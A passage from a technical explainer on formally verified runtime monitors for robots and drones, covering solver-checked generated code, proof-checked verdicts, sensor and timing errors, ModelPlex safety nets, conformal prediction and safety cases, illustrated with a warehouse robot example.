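| Drone altitude | all 20 runs succeeded | median 225 seconds, at most 10 minutes | mostly 650 to 710 MB |
| Network traffic | all 20 runs succeeded | median about 15 minutes, at most nearly 90 | about 3 GB |
| Drone flight phases | 4 runs succeeded, 4 failed, 2 did not finish in three hours | 6 to 16 minutes | 1.4 to 1.7 GB |

The flight-phase runs all used the same program but ended differently because Z3's search can take different paths, some of which don't lead to a proof. A failed run may therefore be due more to the solver than to the monitor. Engineers can try again, but they can't predict how long a proof will take.

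An earlier failure revealed a real problem in the original flight-phase specification, which divided by values that could be zero. For example, it computed the frequency of the readings as one divided by the time since the last reading, so two readings with the same time stamp would make it divide by zero. Finkbeiner and colleagues rewrote the specification without division before the runs in the table.

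The network specification contains an error that the proof could not reveal. According to its description, an alarm should go off when the server receives too many bytes in "push" requests. In the printed specification, the alarm instead depends on a stream called *workload*, which is unrelated to bytes. *Workload* increases by one whenever a separate counter is above 200, and otherwise returns to zero. That counter restarts after 202, so *workload* never exceeds two. The alarm requires a value above 25, so it can never go off.

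The error may be only in the printed listing. If the compiled specification had it too, the verified monitor would give no warning during the heaviest traffic, even though it correctly implemented its specification. The kind of assertion that Dauer and colleagues added to Lola could expose the mistake.

The generated monitors are faster than the RTLola interpreter. The altitude monitor took 6.2 nanoseconds per event, compared with 438 for the interpreter. For the network monitor, the printed figures are 63.4 nanoseconds and 1,535 microseconds, a ratio of about 24,000. Finkbeiner and colleagues call the two results similar, so they probably meant 1,535 nanoseconds, which would make the generated monitor about 24 times as fast.

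### Attaching a proof to every verdict

Checking a verdict can be much easier than reaching it. To show that run B breaks the warehouse rule, a monitor only has to report that a person is near at step 3 and that the robot is not stopped at any step from 3 to 8. However the monitor found these seven facts, a checker only has to look them up in the trace and confirm that the six steps make up the whole window.

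WhyMon is an unverified monitor for MFOTL that outputs its reasons as a proof tree, in which each claim about a formula rests on claims about the formula's parts. *A Verified Proof Checker for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic* provides a checker for these trees and an Isabelle proof that the checker is correct. Since February 2025, the checker has also supported regular expressions, so it now covers the logic of VeriMon+.

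A checker catches wrong verdicts but not missing ones. If the warehouse monitor's counter limit is four instead of five, the monitor reports a violation at step 7 of run B. The checker rejects this report because its proof covers only steps 3 to 7. If the limit is six, the monitor misses the violation at step 8 and produces no proof for the checker to check.

The engineers can close this gap by requiring an explicit verdict for every step. Under the warehouse rule, each verdict is due at most five samples later, so a simple timer can detect a missing one. A faulty monitor could still report that run B satisfies the rule at step 3, but it would have to identify a step in the window at which the robot was stopped, and there is none.

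Proofs can also be long. If the robot has an hour to stop, a proof of a violation must cover 36,001 samples without a stop. The monitor has to store or summarise this evidence, and the checker has to process it.

In *Computer Says No*, Francalanza and Cini (2020) developed a proof system for LTL mainly to explain verdicts to engineers. An engineer can't tell from the verdict "violated" alone which part of a long formula failed, or when. Even if the monitor also returns the whole trace, the engineer still has to redo most of the analysis that the monitor has already done.

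Francalanza and Cini's system has separate rules for proving that a finite trace satisfies a formula and that it violates one. The rules are "local" because they concern only the current trace, so the monitor doesn't have to compute the set of all traces that satisfy the formula. Francalanza and Cini prove the rules sound with respect to LTL's ordinary semantics. The rules are only partially complete, so the system cannot derive some verdicts that a trace determines.

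They also build a monitor from the rules and prove that its verdicts are irrevocable. The monitor reuses unfinished reasoning when the next event arrives. Its analysis of each event always terminates, which matters if the monitored system has to wait for it.

One of their own examples shows why explanations need checking. The formula requires a traffic light not to be red now, but to be red at the next step. A light that stays green satisfies the first part and violates the second, but they write that it violates the first. A checker would reject that explanation because the first entry in the trace is green.

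### What each method still trusts

The table compares the trusted bases. It treats a component as untrusted if the proof would expose its errors.

| Component | VeriMon | CopilotVerifier | Lola to Rust | WhyMon with checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the formula and data | trusted | trusted | trusted | trusted |
| Code generator | Isabelle's generator | untrusted | untrusted for the code, trusted for the annotations | Isabelle's generator, for the checker only |
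| Compiler | OCaml compiler | C compiler | Rust compiler | OCaml compiler, for the checker only |
| Proof software | Isabelle's kernel | verifier and SMT solver | Prusti, Viper and Z3 | Isabelle's kernel |
| Operating system, if any, and hardware | trusted | trusted | trusted | trusted |

The Lola compiler has a mixed entry because it generates both the program and the annotations that Prusti checks the program against. If it mistranslated "less than" as "at most" in both, they would still match, and Prusti would miss the error. CopilotVerifier similarly depends on how it translates the specification for the solver.

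SMT solvers are large, heavily optimised programs, and an error in one could make a false condition appear proved. Isabelle's kernel is much smaller, so people can examine it more thoroughly. But the programs that Copilot and Lola generate suit a robot's controller better than OCaml does. For a single fixed rule on a small device, a larger trusted base during development may be acceptable if it keeps the code on the robot simple.

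Some projects have reduced how much engineers must trust without proof. *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic* uses a verified compiler to extend the guarantee for a ground robot's monitor to machine code. Building the monitor as a circuit can remove the need to trust an operating system. In *Runtime verification of embedded real-time systems*, Reinbacher, Függer and Brauer (2013) designed past-time MTL monitors as hardware blocks and proved their algorithms correct. Engineers who use such a design still have to trust the translation into a circuit and the chip itself.

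The warehouse team could also run a small C or Rust monitor on the robot and check the recorded trace with VeriMon after each shift. A shift produces at most 576,000 events, which VeriMon would process in under two and a half minutes at 4,000 events a second. If the two monitors have separate parsers, comparing their results could expose parsing errors that neither proof covers.

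## What if the monitor is right but its picture of the world is wrong?

A proof about a monitor, even one that extends to the code on the robot, covers only the trace that the monitor receives. Safety in the warehouse depends on the robot's actual position and speed. If the trace differs from what happens in the aisle, a correct monitor can report no violation while the robot runs somebody over.

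Suppose the software that detects people fails to recognise someone in the robot's path. *Near* is then false at every sample, so the warehouse rule, G(near → F[0,5] stopped), holds. If the planner relies on the same detector, the robot doesn't brake. Travelling at 1.5 metres per second, it hits the person about a second after coming within 1.5 metres. A single fault therefore causes both the driving software and the monitor that should catch its mistakes to fail.

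Even one missed sample can change the monitor's verdict. In run B, the person comes near at step 3 and the robot stops at step 9, one sample too late. If the detector misses the person only at step 3, the first window runs from step 4 to step 9 and run B passes.

### An error of 20 centimetres

Suppose the robot moves exactly as in run B, but the monitor's range finder reads 0.2 metres too much.

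| Step | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distance (m) | 1.60 | 1.45 | 1.31 | 1.20 | 1.11 | 1.05 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| Reading (m) | 1.80 | 1.65 | 1.51 | 1.40 | 1.31 | 1.25 | 1.21 | 1.20 |
| Speed (m/s) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

The readings first drop below 1.5 metres at step 5, so the monitor sets the deadline for stopping at step 10. The robot stops at step 9, so the monitor accepts the run, even though it breaks the rule.

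If the engineers know that the error never exceeds 0.2 metres, they can count a person as near whenever the reading is at most 1.7 metres. The monitor then opens the window at step 3 again and reports the violation. They have to lower the speed threshold, however. If speed readings can be off by 0.02 metres per second, the robot should count as stopped only at readings up to 0.03 metres per second. In general, allowing for error means making conditions in the "if" part of a rule easier to meet and conditions in the "then" part harder to meet.

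A run that satisfies the adjusted rule also satisfies the original one at every sample. If a person is really within 1.5 metres, the reading is at most 1.7, so the adjusted rule requires a speed reading of at most 0.03 within five steps, and the true speed is then at most 0.05. (The 15 centimetres that the engineers may have added for movement between samples come on top of this.)

The adjustment can cause false alarms. Suppose the range finder reads 0.2 metres too low during run A, in which the robot stops in time. At step 0 the person is 1.90 metres away and the reading is 1.70, so the adjusted rule requires a stop by step 5. The robot stops at step 7, so the monitor reports a violation that did not happen.

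A monitor can avoid both kinds of wrong answer if it can also return "unknown". It checks each run against both the pessimistic rule, with *near* at 1.7 metres, and an optimistic one, with *near* at 1.3 metres and *stopped* at 0.07 metres per second. If the run satisfies the pessimistic rule, the robot obeyed the original rule. If the run violates the optimistic rule, the robot broke the original. Otherwise the verdict is "unknown".

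With accurate readings, run A satisfies the pessimistic rule, so its verdict is definite. Run B violates the pessimistic rule but satisfies the optimistic one, because the person doesn't come within 1.3 metres until step 5. Its verdict is "unknown", even though the readings are accurate. The robot was one sample late, and at full speed it covers 15 centimetres between samples, so data with an uncertainty of 20 centimetres can't show whether it broke the rule.

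None of this helps with a person whom the detector doesn't see at all, since that isn't a small error in a distance.

### Late messages and wrong clocks

On most robots, the distance and the speed reach the monitor as separate messages. If both are equally late, the verdict is late but correct. If only the distance messages are 0.2 seconds late and the monitor goes by arrival times, the person in run B seems to come near at step 5, and the run passes. If only the speed messages are that late, the robot in run A seems to stop at step 9 instead of step 7, and the monitor raises a false alarm.

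Messages can also change places. In the Robot Operating System (ROS), software components called nodes publish messages on named channels called topics. Messages on one topic usually arrive in the order of publication, but messages on different topics often don't. Ghaffari Saadat, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *ROSMonitoring 2.0*, add a step that restores the order before the monitor's formula sees the messages:

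1. Give each message a time stamp on publication.
2. Store arriving messages in a separate buffer for each topic.
3. Wait until every buffer contains at least one message.
4. Release the message with the earliest time stamp, and repeat from step 3.

They prove that messages leave the buffers in order of publication, on the assumption that each single topic delivers its own messages in order. Suppose the monitor released a message m₂ before a message m₁ that a node had published earlier. By the assumption, the two must belong to different topics. When the monitor released m₂, the buffer for m₁'s topic was not empty, so it held either m₁ or something older. Either way, it held a message with an earlier time stamp than m₂, which the monitor would have released first. (The published proof covers only the case in which m₁ has already arrived, but the other case is just as easy.)

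The printed algorithm also stores messages by time stamp, so if two messages have the same time stamp, the second overwrites the first. This may be rare with fine-grained clocks, but a team that stamps both sensors' messages with a shared sample time would lose half its data.

In the group's case study, the monitor checked a simple drone battery supervisor that reports the charge level and sets warning lights. With reordering, every verdict was correct. Without it, a status report often reached the monitor before the battery reading it was based on, and in every run the monitor reported violations that had not happened.

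The drawback is that the slowest topic holds up all the others. Requests to change the lights came only at the start and when the battery fell to 40% and 30%. After the first request, messages piled up until the sixtieth battery reading, which at 25 readings a second took more than two seconds. That is too long for a warehouse robot that has half a second to stop. If the robot's monitor also received messages from an emergency button that nobody pressed for weeks, it would give no verdicts in that time.

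Reordering can stop the robot's software when the monitor sits between two nodes and passes on only approved messages. In the case study, the monitor couldn't release a light request until the next battery reading arrived, and the supervisor couldn't process that reading until it had a reply to its request. Ghaffari Saadat and colleagues had to restructure the supervisor to avoid this deadlock. They plan to limit waiting times, though messages can end up in the wrong order again if one arrives after the limit. Their reordering works only in ROS 1, the older version of the framework.

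The proof also assumes that the time stamps are correct. If the range finder's computer has a fast clock, by 0.2 seconds, its messages seem 0.2 seconds more recent than they are, and the monitor again accepts run B, even though every message is in order. The sampling rate matters too, because the rule counts steps. If a busy processor delivers only eight samples a second, the half-second deadline becomes 0.625 seconds.

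### Listening to a vehicle's network

Engineers often can't change the software that produces the messages, because they bought the parts from suppliers who don't share the code. *Runtime Monitoring for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems* (2015), Kane's doctoral thesis, deals with such black-box components. Kane's team used a monitor on an autonomous research vehicle that passively read the messages on the vehicle's internal network to determine which atomic propositions were true.

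The rules were MTL formulas in which every future operator had a deadline. The team's algorithm, EgMon, checks eagerly, looking for a verdict as soon as the data allow one instead of always waiting for the deadline. It found violations of several safety requirements in logs from tests of the vehicle. The team also replayed network logs in real time to show that an embedded monitor could keep up.

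A passive monitor can't disturb the vehicle, but it receives only what the components send. A message may show that the controller requested braking without showing that the wheels slowed. Messages also arrive at different rates, so the monitor has to fill the gaps with old values. Suppose the warehouse robot broadcasts its speed at every step, but the distance only at even-numbered steps. At step 3 of run B, the latest distance is still the 1.60 metres from step 2, so *Near* doesn't become true until step 4, and run B passes again.

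Kane's monitoring algorithms have proofs, but the thesis describes its method for mapping the vehicle to a trace as only semi-formal. A logged violation may therefore mean that the vehicle misbehaved, the rule was wrong, or the data were wrong. Engineers can detect some bad data by checking it against physical limits. If the measured distance between the warehouse robot and a person falls from 3.0 to 1.4 metres in two samples taken 0.1 seconds apart, they would have to be approaching each other at 16 metres per second. Their combined top speed is about 3 metres per second, so the reading is wrong. If the data are plausible and another sensor agrees with them, the engineers have to decide whether the behaviour was dangerous. If the alarm was triggered by a technician pushing the robot by hand, for example, the rule probably needs changing.

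### A monitor for the laws of motion

The plausibility check uses a small physical model: a maximum speed. ModelPlex, a tool from Carnegie Mellon University, takes this idea much further by deriving runtime checks from a model already proved safe. The models are written in differential dynamic logic, a logic for programs that contain differential equations.

Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots*, recall a small example that illustrates the method. A robot drives in a straight line towards an obstacle at distance d, and its controller makes a decision at least once every T seconds. In the model, the robot can change speed instantly.

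In the model, the controller may choose any speed v from 0 to V if d ≥ TV, and it may always choose v = 0. Between decisions, the distance d shrinks at the rate v, so d′ = −v.

We can prove by induction that a robot that starts with d ≥ 0 is safe, meaning that d ≥ 0 always holds. The robot moves only when d ≥ TV and covers at most TV in one cycle, so it can't pass the obstacle before the next decision. The same argument applies to every later cycle.

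**Derive the checks.** The proof applies to a real robot only while the robot behaves like the model. For this model, that comes down to two conditions, where t is the time since the last decision and d⁺ the new distance:

- **Controller:** the chosen speed is 0, or d ≥ TV and the speed is between 0 and V.
- **Physics:** t ≤ T and d⁺ = d − v·t.

If the planner's choice fails the controller check, a fallback takes over, as in other forms of runtime assurance. Here the fallback stops the robot. It is part of the model, so the proof covers it too.

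For the warehouse robot, TV is 1.5 × 0.1 = 0.15 metres. If the planner commands full speed at a distance of 0.10 metres, the controller check fails and the robot stops. If the obstacle is a person walking towards the robot at 1 metre per second while the robot moves at full speed, the distance shrinks by 0.25 metres in a cycle instead of 0.15, so the physics check fails. Stopping is still sensible, but the proof no longer guarantees that it is enough, because the model doesn't include moving people.

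### The ground-robot safety net

Real robots can't stop instantly, and no real measurement would satisfy an equation like d⁺ = d − v·t exactly. Bohrer and colleagues therefore built a more realistic model of a robot that accelerates, brakes and follows curves. A planner supplies waypoints, each with a position (x, y) relative to the robot, a curvature for the path and a speed range from vl to vh. The model widens each arc into a band whose width depends on a tolerance ε, so the robot doesn't have to follow the arc exactly.

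The safety theorem is:

A, B, T, ε > 0 ∧ J → [(ctrl; plant)\*] (‖(x, y)‖ ≤ ε → vl ≤ v ≤ vh)

A is the strongest acceleration and B the strongest braking. The square brackets mean "after every possible run of", and the star means that the controller (ctrl) and the motion (plant) alternate any number of times. J is the invariant that the robot is in its band and has enough distance left to reach the permitted speed. The theorem guarantees that whenever the robot is within ε of its waypoint, its speed is in the permitted range.

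To keep J true, the controller has to look one cycle ahead. On a straight path, a robot above the speed limit may choose acceleration a only if

vT + aT²/2 + ((v + aT)² − vh²)/(2B) + ε ≤ distance to the waypoint

The first two terms are the distance covered in the next cycle, and the fraction is the braking distance after that. Suppose the warehouse robot drives at 1.5 metres per second, brakes as hard as in run A (3.75 metres per second squared), and must slow to 0.5 metres per second at the waypoint, with a tolerance of 0.1 metres. To hold its speed for one more cycle, it must be at least 0.15 + 0.27 + 0.1 = 0.52 metres from the waypoint. If it is any closer, the monitor rejects the choice and the robot brakes.

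A robot that never moves would satisfy the safety theorem, so Bohrer and colleagues also proved that the robot can always reach its waypoint at a permitted speed, provided it is moving forward and hasn't passed the waypoint. They checked both theorems in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for differential dynamic logic. The safety proof took 279 manual interactions, and the second proof took 589.

A tool called VeriPhy then compiles the checks and the fallback into machine code and produces a chain of formal proofs connecting this code to the model. The proofs account for rounding in the computer's arithmetic. They hold whatever the planner does, as long as the physics check succeeds.

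The group tried the monitor on a car in AirSim, a driving simulator, with a tolerance of 1 metre. One controller switched between hard left and hard right. Three others, tuned for different speeds, steered in proportion to the error, and amateur human drivers served as a comparison. The controller check rarely failed (in 4.7% of cases at worst). The physics check failed much more often:

| Course | Hard left/right | Slowest proportional controller | Human |
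|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle | 36.8% | 8.23% | 41.3% |
| Tight turns | 18.6% | 3.95% | 21.1% |
| Large clover, at high speed | did not finish | 66% | 48% |

Bohrer and colleagues report no safety violations and write that the guarantees applied "most of the time". But on the clover course, all three proportional controllers failed the physics check 66% of the time, so the absence of violations there is a simulation result that the theorem doesn't guarantee. The fallback, braking at full strength, may not have been active during every failure, because the car could hardly have averaged 29.5 metres per second on that course while braking that hard two-thirds of the time.

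Several assumptions remain even when both checks succeed. The waypoints have to be safe, since the theorem doesn't cover people or obstacles. The brakes have to deliver the braking rate B. The sensors have to be accurate, because the formal guarantee assumes perfect sensing, although Bohrer and colleagues suggest that a larger ε could absorb bounded errors.

The physics check can't replace good sensors, because it uses the same readings. If the range finder on the straight-line robot always reads 0.2 metres too much, d and d⁺ are both too large by that amount, so d⁺ = d − v·t still holds and the check succeeds. The controller check lets the robot drive at a reading of 0.15 metres, by which point it has already hit the obstacle. A sudden jump of 0.2 metres in the readings would fail the physics check at once, so a steady error is more dangerous here.

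### Assumptions behind a mission

Many robots have no detailed physical model, but their planning software still relies on assumptions about how they move. In *Combining Model Checking and Runtime Verification for Safe Robotics*, Desai, Dreossi and Seshia (2017) model-checked the planning software of a surveillance drone. They assumed that when the drone flies from one point to another, it stays within a distance ε of the straight line between them and arrives in time. As an STL formula, with q for the destination, this is:

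tube(ε) U[0,t] close(q, ε)

The planner chooses routes on which the whole tube is free of obstacles, so the drone can't hit anything as long as the formula holds. A monitor checks the formula in flight and alerts the planner if the drone leaves the tube. A small positive robustness score means the drone is close to the edge. The group estimated ε from recorded flights, so a stronger wind than any in the recordings could push the drone out of the tube. In simulation, the monitor caught such departures.

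A broken assumption can make a mission fail without a visible accident. Gorostiaga, Zudaire and colleagues call this a silent mission failure in *Assumption Monitoring of Temporal Task Planning Using Stream Runtime Verification*. Software that plans a mission from an LTL formula guarantees something like "if the assumptions hold, the mission succeeds". If an assumption fails, this guarantee is vacuously true even when the mission fails. A drone on a search-and-rescue flight might tilt while taking a photograph, miss the injured person on the ground, and report that it has searched the area.

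Their monitor, written in a version of Lola, checks that the drone stays within one unit of its target and tilts by less than three degrees while the camera takes a picture, which can take several seconds. It also measures how far the drone has strayed into any no-fly zone. The group ran these checks on data from real flights with a small commercial drone.

The monitor smooths the position readings to keep noise from triggering alarms, but this delays its reaction. With the published settings, the smoothed position reflects about half of a sudden displacement at the first sample and 86% at the second. If a gust pushes the drone 1.5 metres off target, the first smoothed value is about 0.8 metres, which the monitor still classifies as near the target.

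The group also used the monitor to predict the flight path of a simulated fixed-wing aircraft from the current wind. The aircraft had to patrol three locations while the wind grew stronger. On its second trip from the first location to the second, the predicted error rose above 100 metres, and the aircraft calculated new routes until one led to the target. Later the wind became too strong, and the aircraft flew home. The forecast depends on a simplified model of the aircraft, which can also be wrong.

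### When a neural network supplies the facts

When a robot uses cameras, a trained network usually estimates the distances, and nobody can state a maximum error for those estimates. Some researchers use a statistical bound instead. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called conformal prediction to monitor past-time STL rules from images.

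To calibrate a network that estimates a rule's robustness score, engineers run it on recorded drives for which they know the true score. At one random moment in each drive, they record how much the network overestimated the score, counting underestimates as zero. Hoxha and colleagues used 1,066 such drives in one experiment. With that many drives, the engineers set q to the 961st smallest error for 90% confidence. The monitor then subtracts q from every new estimate and reports "safe" if the result is at least zero and "uncertain" otherwise.

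The guarantee depends on the next drive being of the same kind as the recorded ones, an assumption statisticians call exchangeability. The next drive's error is then equally likely to take any rank among all 1,067, so the chance that it is no larger than q is at least 961/1,067, or just over 90%. If a warehouse collects its recordings in summer, the guarantee does not cover dark winter afternoons.

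The guarantee covers one random moment in a drive. To cover every moment of a drive at once, the engineers have to use the largest error in each drive, which makes q much bigger. Hoxha and colleagues compared the two guarantees on recorded traffic from Waymo, a developer of self-driving cars. One rule required enough clearance in front over the past 1.6 seconds, and the test drives always satisfied it. The better of their monitors for this rule certified 85.5% of moments as safe under the single-moment guarantee, but only 40.7% under the whole-drive guarantee.

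A monitor can also meet a 90% guarantee and still often be wrong when a rule is broken. One of the safety-critical rules held 96% of the time, and when the same monitor reported "safe", it was right in 98.5% of cases. But it also certified as safe 31.9% of the moments when the rule was broken, which were too rare to affect the average much. Another version of the monitor, which estimates the present values at each step and combines them over time, certified only 10.4% of these moments as safe, but it answered "uncertain" more often. In a warehouse where someone is near the robot 1% of the time, a monitor could be wrong at all of those moments and still be right 99% of the time.

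The Waymo experiment was also easier than it may sound, because the network never had to find a pedestrian in a real photograph. The cars' movements were real, but the images were small bird's-eye drawings that the group generated from the recorded positions.

*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) bases a monitor's rules on similarity between camera images instead of distances in metres. A pretrained network turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar scenes. Engineers supply reference images of, for example, a gripper holding an object. The proposition "holding" is true when the embedding of the current image is within a threshold of one of the references, and ordinary temporal operators combine such propositions into rules. On five recorded episodes with real robot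 arms, the propositions matched the correct labels 94% of the time on average, compared with 57% for a small model that answered questions about the images. In one of the five, the monitor got the order of the steps wrong because the embeddings of different steps were too similar.

Conformal prediction can set the threshold here as well. Engineers find the largest distance at which the proposition was true in each recorded demonstration, then choose a threshold that covers most of these distances. The monitor then rarely misses a true proposition, but it accepts more false ones. In a navigation test, the monitor detected 93% of real arrivals at a goal, up from 83%, but 79% of the arrivals it reported were real, down from 87%.

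Kapoor and colleagues describe this threshold as the safety-oriented choice. That is true for *near* in the warehouse rule, because the monitor should not overlook a person. For *stopped*, however, the threshold reduces safety because it makes the monitor more likely to classify a slowly rolling robot as stationary and so miss violations.

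## What does a correct monitor add to a safety case?

Even with perfect sensors, a monitor prevents an accident only if its rule addresses the right danger and the robot stops in time after an alarm. Engineers combine such claims in a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and environment. They often draw it as a tree, with the main claim at the top and test results, analyses and proofs at the bottom.

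### A safety case for the warehouse robot

The main claim might be that the robot will not run into anyone while it carries goods through this warehouse at up to 1.5 metres per second on a dry floor. The part of the argument that relies on the monitor starts from the hazard, a moving robot hitting a person, and has five links.

| Link | Claim | Evidence | Support from semantics or proof |
|---|---|---|---|
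| Hazard to requirement | A robot that stops within half a second of a person coming within 1.5 metres does not hit them | Hazard analysis, brake tests, measurements of how people walk in the aisles | None |
| Requirement to formula | G(near → F[0,5] stopped) expresses the requirement | Reviews, example runs, comparison with rival formulas | The semantics fixes what the formula means, but people must judge whether they want that |
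| Aisle to trace | *Near* and *stopped* are true when they should be, ten times a second | Sensor tests, calibration records, timing measurements | None |
| Trace to verdict | The monitor reports a violation exactly when the trace settles that the formula is false | Correctness proof, tests of the installed program | Full, if the trusted base is sound |
| Verdict to response | The brakes engage soon enough after a violation | Measured delays, brake tests | The proof establishes at which sample the verdict comes |

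The proof fully supports only one link, but other evidence depends on that link. Suppose the engineers cite a thousand shifts without a reported violation. If the monitor's counter runs to six instead of five, some of those shifts may have contained runs like run B, where the robot stops one sample too late. With a proved monitor, the engineers can conclude from the same record that every recorded trace satisfied the formula.

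### When a correct verdict comes too late

Suppose the planner fails and the robot doesn't brake at all when it comes within 1.5 metres of a person standing still. The monitor can't report a violation of the half-second rule until half a second has passed. By then the robot has travelled 0.75 metres and has 0.75 metres left. Emergency braking at 5 metres per second squared takes

v²/(2b) = 1.5²/(2 · 5) = 0.225 metres

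That leaves 0.525 metres, which the robot covers in 0.35 seconds at full speed. If the brakes engage more than 0.35 seconds after the verdict is due, the robot hits the person even though the monitor was right. Sampling can use up another tenth of a second, because the robot may already be almost 15 centimetres inside the zone at the first "near" sample.

If the person is walking towards the robot faster than about 0.65 metres per second, a slow walk, the two collide before the robot has stopped, even if the brakes engage as soon as the half-second is over.

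The engineers therefore need a monitor that acts before the robot breaks the requirement. Emergency braking from full speed takes 0.3 seconds, so the brakes must engage within 0.2 seconds of the person coming near. Let k be the number of samples since then, v the current speed and τ the delay between the monitor's alarm and the braking. The monitor can safely wait for the next sample if

0.1(k + 1) + τ + v/5 ≤ 0.5

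provided the robot doesn't speed up in the meantime. Otherwise it triggers the emergency brake, unless the robot has already stopped. The table shows the highest speed at which the monitor can still wait, in metres per second, and the speeds in the two example runs.

| Samples since the person came near | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit with no delay | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 |
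| Limit with a delay of 0.1 seconds | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Run A | 1.5 | 1.13 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0 |
| Run B | 1.5 | 1.25 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

With no delay, run A stays within the limits. Run B exceeds them at the third sample after the person came near. The emergency brake then stops the robot just in time, 0.45 seconds after the person came near. With a delay of 0.1 seconds, both runs exceed the limit at the first sample, although the robot in run A would have stopped in time by itself.

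Such a false alarm can do harm. If the friction coefficient between a crate and the robot's platform is 0.4, the crate starts to slide when the robot brakes harder than about 3.9 metres per second squared. The crate stays in place when the robot brakes at 3.75, as in run A, but slides under the emergency brake.

### Run-time assurance in aviation

Aircraft designers have a standard that separates the safety limit from the point at which the monitor acts. ASTM F3269-21, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021, still listed as active), is mainly for drones with "complex functions", such as neural networks, that developers can't certify in the usual way. A monitor observes the complex function or the whole aircraft, and a switch passes control to a recovery function when necessary. The complex function can be a human pilot, as on some F-16 fighters,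 where an automatic system takes over when the aircraft is about to hit the ground and returns control once the aircraft is clear of the terrain.

Designers must define two boundaries. The outer one, the "predefined bounds", marks the limits of safe operation, and crossing it means the whole arrangement has failed. The monitor acts at the inner one, the trigger threshold. In the warehouse, the half-second requirement is the outer boundary and the speed limits in the table are the inner one. A monitor that checked only the original formula would report a violation only after the safety system had failed.

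ASTM requires designers to account for every delay from the sensor input to the end of the recovery, and recommends that they specify an acceptable rate of false alarms. They should also prevent rapid switching between the two functions.

They must also work out the system's coverage, the set of conditions in which both the monitor and the recovery function work:

D_RTA = D_RF ∩ D_M

D_M contains the conditions in which a monitor can detect misbehaviour, and D_RF contains those in which a recovery function can keep the aircraft safe. *ASTM F3269*, a paper by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues on the standard's revision, explains that designers have to close any gaps in this coverage with new monitors or recovery functions, or forbid operation in those conditions. Suppose the warehouse floor is wet and the brakes deliver only 2 metres per second squared. The robot then takes 0.75 seconds to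 stop from full speed, so it can't meet the half-second deadline however early the monitor reacts. Driving at full speed on a wet floor is therefore outside the coverage, even though the monitor works perfectly.

Nagarajan and colleagues add that the monitor, switch and recovery function need the same level of assurance that regulators would have demanded of the complex function. If that function is a planner whose failure could kill someone, the monitor has to meet the strictest level, and a correctness proof could be part of the evidence.

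### Monitors at every level of the system

Schirmer, Torens and colleagues point out in *A Hierarchy of Monitoring Properties for Autonomous Systems* that aviation standards specify what a monitor must achieve but not how to build one. They propose formal specification languages to fill this gap, partly because engineers can trace an operator such as "always" back to a sentence in the requirements.

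The standards for aircraft development and safety assessment, ARP 4754 and ARP 4761, distinguish three levels: items (such as a single sensor), systems and the whole aircraft. *Specifying Monitors for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (Schirmer, 2025) assigns monitors to these levels and adds two more, the mission and the operation.

| Level | Schirmer's example | A warehouse counterpart |
|---|---|---|
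| Item | The laser scanner delivers a valid measurement at least once a second | The range finder delivers a reading ten times a second |
| System | Acceleration readings match the change in speed | Two range finders agree to within 20 centimetres |
| Aircraft | After a command to climb, the altimeter shows a climb within a second | After a command to brake, the robot slows down |
| Mission | The drone visits its waypoints in the right order | The battery lasts until the delivery |
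| Operation | The drone lands within 30 seconds if an emergency helicopter arrives | The robot stays in the aisles that the safety case covers |

The operation level reflects SORA, a method of assessing the risk of drone flights. A drone that falls once in a thousand hours may be acceptable if it flies only over unpopulated land. In the warehouse, the item and system monitors provide evidence that the trace matches what happens in the aisle, which a proof about the main monitor can't show.

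### Starting from what could defeat the argument

In *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023) propose using the safety case to decide what to monitor, rather than monitoring whatever data is already available, as teams often do. Before deployment, engineers go through the safety case's claims and evidence and ask what could happen in operation to defeat each one. For each such event, they define what to monitor, a criterion for judging it and a trigger.

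In their example, a self-driving car's safety case includes the claim that the object detector meets its safety requirement. The operator counts missed pedestrians across the fleet, and one trigger is a rate per 1,000 miles that is 10% higher than in testing. Other triggers are a camera that has not been calibrated for six months and an unapproved version of the detection software. Some of these monitors are therefore office procedures rather than programs on the vehicle.

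One claim in the warehouse safety case is that the brakes slow the robot at 5 metres per second squared. Worn brakes would make this false, so the engineers could measure the deceleration in every emergency stop. Another claim is that the correctness proof applies to the installed monitor. A software update could make this false, so the robot could compare the monitor's checksum with the approved version's each time it starts.

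After a trigger, the team assesses which parts of the safety case are in doubt. If the robot is still safe, perhaps because a second sensor detects the people the first one missed, the team documents why. Otherwise, it takes action, such as lowering the speed limit or withdrawing the fleet.

The missed-pedestrian trigger would be hard to apply. A vehicle can't count the people it failed to detect, so the operator needs another sensor or a human reviewer to find them. Misses may also be too rare to reveal an increase quickly. Suppose the warehouse detector missed one person in every 1,000 approaches during testing. A 10% increase would be two standard deviations above the expected count only after about 400,000 approaches, with 440 misses instead of 400. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy illustrate the method with a simplified example and leave its evaluation by independent engineers to future work.

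### Assurance that continues during the mission

*Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems through Ground Control Software*, by Sljivo, Mavridou and colleagues at NASA's Ames Research Center, connects a safety case to live monitors. Their system, Troupe, is a fleet of rovers that map unknown terrain together. One hazard is that a rover miscalculates its position and drives into an obstacle.

The team draws each hazard as a bow-tie diagram, with causes on the left, consequences on the right and protective measures in between. For the position hazard, the main measure is a filter that smooths the noisy position readings. Very large errors can disrupt the filter, so two further checks are meant to catch them first. The initial estimate was that each check would catch 99% of such errors.

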